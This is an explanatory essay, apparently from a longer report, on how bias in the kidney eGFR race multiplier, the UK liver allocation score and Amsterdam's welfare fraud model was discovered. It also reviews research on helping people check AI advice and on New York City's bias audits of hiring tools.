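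For many years, the standard formulas for estimating kidney function included the patient's race. A 1999 version and its 2009 successor both raised the estimate for Black patients, and the 2009 version did so by multiplying it by 1.159. The formulas included this adjustment because Black participants in the studies behind them had better measured kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level.

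Medical journals published the formulas, and websites offered free calculators. Many American laboratories printed two results on each report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Every patient who received such a report could see how the result changed when only race changed.

The multiplier affected access to transplants because American patients who are not yet on dialysis start accumulating waiting time only when their eGFR falls to 20 or below. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 formula gives an eGFR of about 18, so his waiting time can start. If his record lists him as Black, the multiplier raises the result to about 21, and he can't start until his kidneys worsen enough to bring his unadjusted result down to about 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159).

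Few patients could have seen this in their own treatment. Even a patient who saw both numbers on his laboratory report would have needed to know that the transplant system had a threshold of 20 and which number his hospital used. Medical students and doctors led the campaign against the multiplier in the late 2010s. A widely read 2020 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones listed the multiplier among many race adjustments in medicine. In 2021 a task force of kidney specialists recommended a formula without race, 22 years after the first version appeared.

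In June 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant policy, banned kidney function formulas that include a race variable. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* acknowledges that these formulas could overestimate Black candidates' kidney function and delay the start of their waiting time. A ban alone would have left those candidates behind people who had started earlier, so in December 2022 OPTN's board also voted to restore the lost time.

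The correction took effect in January 2023, and hospitals had to do most of the work. UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the system, required them in its *Implementation notice* to identify the Black candidates on their lists, work out who should have qualified sooner, and request the change. Hospitals also had to write twice to all their kidney candidates, regardless of race.

The OPTN rules still required hospitals to document, for each patient, an eGFR result over 20 with the old formula that would have been 20 or less with a race-neutral one. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *eGFR Patient Notification Letter* (2023), a template for hospitals, tells the patient that the hospital's records identify her as Black, that she may be owed waiting time, and that staff will work with her doctor or dialysis centre to look for the old laboratory reports.

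One patient, named Evans, posted her letter on TikTok. According to Good Morning America, her waiting time had officially started in April 2019, and the new calculation moved the start to 2015. After years on the list, she was shocked to learn that the formula had left about four years out of her official waiting time.

The American Kidney Fund reports that more than 21,000 people had their waiting time corrected, gaining just over a year and a half on average and more than 31,000 years in total. It also reports a study that associated the policy change with about five more transplants among Black patients for every 1,000 listings. Large gains in waiting time can lead to a much smaller change in transplants because extra waiting time moves people up the list without increasing the number of kidneys available. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) is a proposal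 to the OPTN board on monitoring whether hospitals follow the policy.

The formula treated patients differently by race, and this delayed many Black patients. Kidney specialists argued less about that than about the formula's accuracy. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the replacement in 2021, found that the 2009 formula overestimated measured kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. Their new formula underestimates it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimates it by 3.9 in everyone else. Removing race therefore left an error, which for Black patients now tends to start the waiting time early instead of late. A lower estimate can also disadvantage patients, since doctors avoid or reduce some medicines for people with weak kidneys.

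### The UK's score for allocating livers

Since March 2018, the UK has offered many donated livers to named patients on a national list. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aim was to gain more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list. When a liver becomes available, a formula calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

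NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as a patient's estimated survival over the next five years with this liver, minus their estimated survival over the same five years on the waiting list. The five-year limit can change who gets the liver. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without it and 12 with it. Over their lifetimes, the younger patient would gain 32 years and the older one 11. Counting only the first five years, the younger patient gains two years and the older one four, so the older patient gets the liver.

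Researchers tested this in 2024 with records from 1,808 patients at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 on the standard measures of liver disease, but their scores were nearly twice as high.

| Median, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
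| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The second row differs little between patients, because most patients of any age survive five years after a transplant. The score therefore depends almost entirely on a patient's predicted survival without one. Some older patients could reach a score that made an offer likely before they were ill enough to meet the usual minimum for a transplant, while many younger patients had to be extremely ill to reach it.

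Younger patients also wait longer for a transplant. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60, according to Personnel Today. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* put the gap at 156 days in 2023.

Unusually, patients were involved at both the start and the end of this discovery. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote a patient group that warned officials in 2015, three years before the launch, that "capping survival at five years" would understate the benefit to younger people. The group had no scores or outcomes and worked this out from a description of what the formula would predict.

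The warning led to no changes, and later patients had to rediscover the problem. Narayanan and colleagues retell the *Financial Times*' account of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew very little about it. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She then found a web calculator, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, that let her see how strongly the score favoured older patients.

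Harrison's team could build the calculator only because enough of the formula was public. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) is a public 25-page policy. Even so, PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease, complained in its *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) that the weight of each variable was unclear.

Doctors found another fault that would have been hard to spot by reading the formula or knowing its aim. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) created simulated patients with liver disease, then added liver cancer and recalculated their scores. Cancer made patients less likely to be offered a liver, because the formula predicted that they would survive about twice as long without a transplant if they had it. During most of the scheme's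 first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. They were also about 1.6 times as likely as other patients to leave the list because they had died or become too ill.

Narayanan and colleagues think the fault went unnoticed because the formula used separate models, built from different data, for patients with and without cancer. Nobody could find the fault by looking at the sign of a single coefficient. The transplant service updated the formula in October 2022.

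One liver specialist had told the *Financial Times* that people under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. A spokesperson for the service replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three years, and another 285 by other routes. Fewer than a third of these 418 transplants therefore came through the score. The figures disprove the claim that younger patients had no chance, but whether they had an equal chance depends on how many of them were waiting and how ill they were.

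The service's stronger defence is that the scheme saves lives. Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies confirmed this, but suspect that the move from regional to national lists explains part of it. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, also describes the change from local offers within donor zones. That change makes it hard to separate the effect of the formula from that of a bigger pool. The official monitoring figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that, before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year.

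The same review reports outcomes by group, which a critic would want to see. The median age of adults joining the list has stayed at around 55, but the age mix of recipients of livers covered by the scheme changed by more than chance would explain. The figures are free to download, though a patient would have to find them among dozens of pages of tables.

There is strong evidence of an age gap in the scores, but whether the gap is unfair remains disputed. The formula favours people who are predicted to die sooner, and many would regard that as a good reason for the gap. British law also permits different treatment by age if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The case for the gap is weaker if the predictions are wrong, as the Edinburgh researchers warn they may be. Favouring people who are predicted to die sooner also fits poorly with the scheme's stated aim of gaining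 as many years of life as possible.

An official review has since recommended substantial changes. PSC Support's *NLOS* describes a September 2025 draft that would stop the scheme from using age as an unadjusted variable, introduce an appeals process and provide a tool for calculating scores. Ten years after the patient group's warning, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its work and that Ian Rowe, who had co-written the letter about cancer patients, would help lead the implementation.

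### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Dutch cities had reason to be careful with welfare models. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports had reconstructed one that Rotterdam used to score people on benefits for fraud risk. It gave higher risk scores to people with limited Dutch and to those who seemed shy to a social worker, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). People couldn't find out whether the model had put them on its list, or why.

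Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications that might need further investigation. An employee then looked into them. The city listed the model in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms and stated there that the model used 15 data points and that staff had tested it for bias on characteristics including age, country of birth and nationality.

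Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. A curve shows how each contribution changes with the input's value, and a specialist could read every curve. Sex and nationality weren't among the inputs.

Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The city reduced these gaps by giving some past cases more weight in training and others less. When it tried the revised model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, according to an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. The model was also not effective enough, and the city abandoned it.

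No one could have predicted this reversal from the curves, because the error rate for women also depends on which women apply and how many of them are entitled to benefits. The people who applied during the pilot may have differed from those in the training data. A short pilot also contains few wrongly flagged applications from each group, so chance may have contributed to the reversal.

The city found the gaps within months because it had planned to measure them. The public learned the details in 2025, after journalists filed a records request and received several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. This was far more than most public bodies release, and it allowed the journalists to check the city's account.

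Nobody has tested in court whether Smart Check discriminated unlawfully. The city had measured the disparities and did not want to defend them. Ending the project did not make the selection of applications fair, since caseworkers can have biases too.

### Who noticed and what they needed

The people who first identified each problem used quite different evidence.

| Disparity | Who identified it first | What they used | When |
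|---|---|---|---|
| Austria: lower scores for women | Journalists and researchers | Printed coefficients | Within weeks of publication |
| Kidney formula: later waiting time for Black patients | Doctors and medical students | Printed formula and transplant rules | Nearly two decades after the first version |
| Liver score: lower priority for younger adults | A patient group | Description of the planned score | Three years before launch |
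| Liver score: lower priority for cancer patients | Doctors | Simulated patients | Within about four years of launch |
| Amsterdam: more errors against women and Dutch nationals | The city | Error rates by group | During the pilot |

None of these discoveries came from a person studying the decision in their own case. Evans shows most clearly how little one case can reveal, because she lost about four years of waiting time and found out from a letter. A rejected Austrian job seeker or an Amsterdam applicant under investigation would have been no better able to see how the system treated other people.

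The liver patients are a partial exception. Meredith, who was affected, discovered the bias, but she needed a calculator to see what the formula did with other patients' details. The group that wrote in 2015 succeeded with even less, because its members understood how young people live with liver disease and could see what a five-year limit would leave out. Affected people may therefore be better at judging a system's aim than at spotting its effects, provided someone tells them the aim early and in plain words.

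Openness helped outsiders in all four cases, but to very different degrees. It helped most in Austria, where the formula used sex directly and reporters only had to read it. The kidney formula was just as easy to read and used race just as openly, but doctors applied it for about 20 years before enough of them objected. Most of them probably accepted the researchers' explanation for the multiplier, as Selbst and Barocas would expect with a rule that sounds sensible.

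Amsterdam is the weakest example of the pattern. The city discovered the reversal from its own figures. Openness mattered later, when journalists examined what had happened. If the city had published all 15 curves but never counted the errors, outsiders would probably have praised the model.

We also can't tell from these cases how often openness leads to discovery. They are well known because somebody found the problem. A formula whose unequal effect nobody has examined, whether public or secret, would not appear in any list of examples. Rotterdam's model shows that journalists can sometimes expose a system its owner never meant to open, if they can obtain enough material to rebuild it.

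Finding a problem didn't guarantee a remedy either. The Austrian data protection authority acted within two years, but on other grounds. British officials kept the five-year limit even though they had the patient group's objection before they launched the liver score. American kidney patients got the most complete remedy because the transplant network ordered hospitals to search their records for people the formula had delayed.

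## Measures that make checking possible

American kidney patients eventually had an institution looking for mistakes on their behalf, but few people who use AI systems or are judged by them have one, so researchers and lawmakers have tried other measures. Some change what a single user sees, and others produce comparisons between groups. Each can meet some of the four conditions for checking: faithful reasons, reasons a person can understand, something to compare them with, and the time and standing to act.

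### Making people think before they accept advice

Doctors and pilots use checklists and pauses to stop themselves acting on a first impression. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them on people receiving advice from a simulated AI. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

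Some of the 199 participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
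| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people who used it still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. It also hardly changed the overall score. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%, probably because people rejected some good advice. That tradeoff may be worthwhile where accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

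The three designs didn't differ significantly, so it isn't clear that deciding first works better than a simple delay. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who most liked and trusted their version tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. With forcing, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the whole replacement right 11% of the time when the AI was wrong, up from 2%. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

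Later results are mostly favorable. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing among the measures that had a positive effect, and showing the AI's uncertainty among those that did not. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forcing users to pause when they trusted the AI highly made their final decisions more accurate. Showing a ten-second "AI is thinking" message when trust was low did not help users who were relying on the AI too little.

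*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions instead of delays. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the resulting draft. One group first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, and a third did both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't add to mental effort, while asking both questions may have been worse than asking one. But participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that surveyed its users to choose between the two would probably pick the less effective question.

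The clearest failure comes from a higher-stakes experiment, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three forcing designs tested reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced. In the hiring experiment with the personality score, the AI's reasoning still swayed people who had decided first. Fernandes and colleagues recommend drawing out users' own reasoning before they see the AI's, though people in their experiment could press the button without having settled on an answer.

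Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's output gives them a little time to think and a judgment of their own to compare with it. It doesn't give them facts they lack. A loan officer who decides first will often notice that the computer misread an employment date. But if he shares the bank's belief that people new to a job are poor risks, he will refuse the same applicants as the computer and feel more certain about it.

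### Links to sources and visible contradictions

A link lets the user compare the AI's answer with an outside source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a fictional chatbot, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

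| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Minutes spent when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.05 |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.44 |

Links helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, while an explanation alone helped only when the AI was right. People took about 11 seconds longer with links than with a bare answer when the AI was right, and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. They probably spent some of the extra time working out why the source and the chatbot disagreed.

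Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how often the AI is right. Adding one raises people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 8.7 points when it is wrong. These effects cancel out when the AI is right about 57% of the time. If a chatbot is right more often than that, people would get more answers correct with both links and an explanation, but they would also miss more of its mistakes. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate chatbot the same way, which the experiment didn't test.

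Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. On the AI's wrong answers, people who clicked were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and ignored them. Clicking roughly doubled the time they spent, from 1.08 minutes to 2.11. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may have helped less than the gap in accuracy suggests. Kim and colleagues had also made sure that the links were real and relevant. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support the claim, and such a link could make a wrong answer seem more credible.

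Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. There were only three self-contradictory explanations, so the difference may partly reflect the questions involved. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions.

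### Marking suspect steps in a reasoning trace

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for checking long reasoning traces. It splits a trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks factual claims against a web search. For logical steps, a language model translates the sentences into formulas, and a program called Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows from them. The user sees errors in red, with lines leading to every later step that relied on them.

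The researchers measured ReasonDiag's accuracy on 13 traces whose errors they had labeled by hand. It caught 80.1% of the errors, but only 30.6% of the sentences it marked were wrong. GPT-5, given a simple instruction to judge each sentence, caught 65.8% of the errors, and 43.2% of the sentences it marked were wrong. At those average rates, in a trace with 20 errors, ReasonDiag would catch about 16 and also mark about 36 correct sentences, while GPT-5 would catch about 13 and mark about 17 correct sentences.

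| | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 16 | 36 | 4 |
| GPT-5 with a simple instruction | 13 | 17 | 7 |

ReasonDiag therefore finds three more errors but also raises about 19 more false alarms. The researchers chose this balance deliberately, because a reader can dismiss a false alarm but has to search the whole trace for an unmarked error. That is sensible for a reader who has time, but a user in a hurry who finds that two in three marks are wrong may start to ignore them all.

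Sixteen people tried the tool in sessions of about 50 minutes and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. One mathematics student followed the red lines back through a 97-step calculation to where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit. Nobody did the same tasks without the tool, so the ratings show that people liked it but not how much it helped. One participant said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

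The tool also needs the full trace, which the large American developers now mostly withhold. It checks whether the written steps are true and follow from one another, but not whether they influenced the decision. It might flag a logical leap that a reader would miss, since Z3 rejects a conclusion that depends on an unstated assumption. But it can't identify an unstated factor, such as religion in the loan example.

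### How often people question a chatbot

Participants in an experiment know that someone is watching what they do with the answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead examined what people do on their own, using 98,007 real conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to donate. A language model read 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. The model labeled each of these replies as checking ("What is your source?"), challenging ("That's wrong, it closes on Monday") or carrying on.

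People checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies, but in the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, they did so in over 70%. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more than twice as likely to fall in that tenth as those that began with a writing task, perhaps because a user finds out quickly when a computer fix doesn't work.

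The chatbots gave users little to inspect. About 31.9% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure includes some phrases that were wrongly counted as appeals to authority. After a rough correction, answers that invoked an authority outnumbered those with a web address by about 16 to one. A user who responds to an unsourced answer by asking "Are you sure?" is still relying on the same chatbot.

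Reasoning traces had no consistent link with either kind of question. Answers with a trace were associated more with challenges in one collection and more with checks in the other. The collections cover different chatbots and users, so these results provide little evidence of how a trace affects any one reader.

People may have checked some of the other 71.3% of answers before accepting them, since the records don't include clicks on links or searches in another window. Someone who looked up a deadline, found that the chatbot was right and moved on is counted as accepting the answer, just like someone who never thought about it. People who read an answer and left don't appear at all. Biswas and Lin also didn't determine which answers were correct, so they can't say how many of the challenges were justified or how much of the acceptance was overreliance. One person reviewed samples of the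 checks and challenges and agreed with about nine in ten of the model's labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

Agreement with an AI is weak evidence of reliance on it, because a person may have reached the same view independently. A better measure, described in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. Researchers can also record behavior that a chat record would almost entirely miss. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a study that logged how 77 people worked with a chatbot that had plausible falsehoods planted in its answers. Those who relied on it too much often pasted whole paragraphs and skipped reading the task, while the others moved through the material in small steps.

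### What New York's bias audits contain

Screen design cannot show a rejected applicant how a system treats other people. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is meant to provide that comparison for hiring. It covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates and that substantially assists or replaces a human decision. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use such a tool in the city without a bias audit and the required notices. The audit must be independent and less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days in advance. Fines start at $500, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026).

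For a tool that selects candidates, the city's rules require the auditor to calculate the share of each group that the tool selects, then divide it by the share for the most-selected group. The result is called the impact ratio. If the bank with the five-year address rule used the same rule to hire staff, and passed 42% of group A and 24% of group B, its audit would have to report an impact ratio of 0.57 for group B. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

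For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap at the cutoff the employer actually uses. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median, giving a ratio of 1, even though men get most of the interviews.

The audits have other gaps. They cover race and sex but not age or disability. An audit may pool results from several employers that use the same product, so the published figure may not describe the employer that rejected a particular applicant. The audits also don't test whether the tool predicts good work, which an employer would need to show to justify a low ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.57 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under another law.

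Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, written while the city was drafting its rules, described a right to request alternative methods as one of the law's benefits. Under the final rules, the notice must explain how to make such a request, but the employer doesn't have to offer an alternative.

### Who complies and who enforces

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some don't use hiring software and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Employers make that decision themselves and don't have to publish it, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts no report is breaking the law.

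Nearly all the audits the students found had impact ratios above 0.8, the usual rule-of-thumb threshold. The tools may really be that even-handed, or employers whose audits came out badly may have decided that the law didn't apply to their tools and not published the results. The published reports aren't enough to tell which, because they leave out any audits that employers withheld.

The latest official review of enforcement is a December 2025 audit by New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors judged enforcement "ineffective". The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

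The department relied heavily on complaints but received only two in two years, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Part of the reason may be that the city's telephone line misrouted three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. A more basic problem is that applicants often don't know a tool has screened them, as the comptroller's office said in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). People wronged by an employer that posts neither a notice nor an audit are therefore the least likely to complain.

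Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. The city has a similar weakness in its own offices. In August, City & State (2026) reported that another state audit had criticized the city for relying on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use.

### Other ways to compare groups

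New York chose only one of several ways to find out how a system treats different groups.

| Measure | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Published group outcome data | A comparison between groups | Why the gap exists and whether it is justified |
| Paired tests by an auditor | The effect of one attribute, even an unstated one | Harm that a rule does through a proxy |
| Access for a regulator | Records, and the power to act on them | Any protection until the regulator looks |
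| Complaints by a representative body | Time and standing for people who lack them | The comparison data, unless the body can get them |

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many American lenders to report the result of each mortgage application along with the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex, and the government publishes most of the data. For most other consumer loans, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about these traits. The rule is meant to prevent discrimination, but it can leave lenders with no direct way to measure it.

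Paired tests need no such records. An auditor who can run the system can change one detail in thousands of applications, and the automated search for unstated factors shows that much of this work can be done without a person. Paired tests miss a proxy such as the two-year job rule, which refusal rates can reveal. They would catch a tool that marks down each woman for her sex, but refusal rates could miss it if the women who applied were better qualified than the men, because the tool could still select both at equal rates.

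Auditors need the company's permission to run most systems, but regulators may not need it. Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives national authorities access to the documentation and datasets behind high-risk systems and, under stricter conditions, to the source code. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a nonprofit group complain on a person's behalf, which helps people who can't face a dispute alone. It also lets member states allow such groups to act without anyone's instruction. These groups can spot a pattern in refusal letters, but they still need someone with access to the records to compare those cases with other people's.

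### Who should do the checking

All the group measures put an expert between the system and the person it affects. Supporters can argue that no applicant could detect a gap alone, since detecting the bank's 18-point gap takes about 200 decisions and detecting a 3.7-point gap takes thousands. Most people also don't want to do the checking. They leave links unopened, and many of those who answered the law school questions with a full trace in front of them followed the chatbot.

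Journalists, doctors and statisticians found most of the known problems in deployed AI systems, and the people who benefited didn't have to read a formula. Murray-Rust and colleagues quote the transparency researcher David Heald, who wrote that openness works only if there are "external receptors capable of processing the information". On this view, people can rely on a bias audit as patients rely on a drug trial.

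Critics reply that the arrangement only moves the problem. An applicant who can't assess a hiring tool can't assess its auditor either, and in New York the employer picks and pays the auditor. O'Neill's demand that information be assessable applies to an audit summary as much as to an algorithm. The applicant has no way to know if the auditor or the city department does its work badly. The department did its work badly for two years, and another institution discovered the failure.

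Experts also choose the questions. New York's officials decided that audits would cover race and sex, so the audits give no figures on age or disability. British transplant officials had plenty of expertise, but they went ahead with a five-year limit even after a patient group told them it would disadvantage the young. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that transparency should connect to people's lives and to something they can do about a decision. They complain that most explanation work produces technical objects that the public can't use.

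In one example, people did the checking themselves. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, clients could see a worker's record, but workers knew little about clients and couldn't easily compare notes. Two researchers built Turkopticon, which let workers post reviews of clients. It needed no auditor, and it helped workers avoid bad clients and organize for better jobs.

Turkopticon worked because each worker could see what the reviews were about, such as whether a client had paid. A worker couldn't have seen a 3.7-point difference in how clients treated men and women, and a thousand volunteer reviews would have measured it poorly. The critics' best examples are about a system's purpose or treatment that people experience directly, while the supporters' best examples are about rates. Discrimination through a proxy usually shows up in rates, so the case for experts seems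 stronger here to the extent that someone can check the experts.

New York's rules partly achieve that. The published summary must include the number of applicants in each category as well as the ratios, so a union's statistician can redo the division and see whether a ratio is based on 40 people or 40,000. She can't see the underlying records and would have to trust that the employer supplied all of them. Applicants without a statistician can learn something from the comptroller's audit, because they don't need to understand impact ratios to compare one problem with 17.
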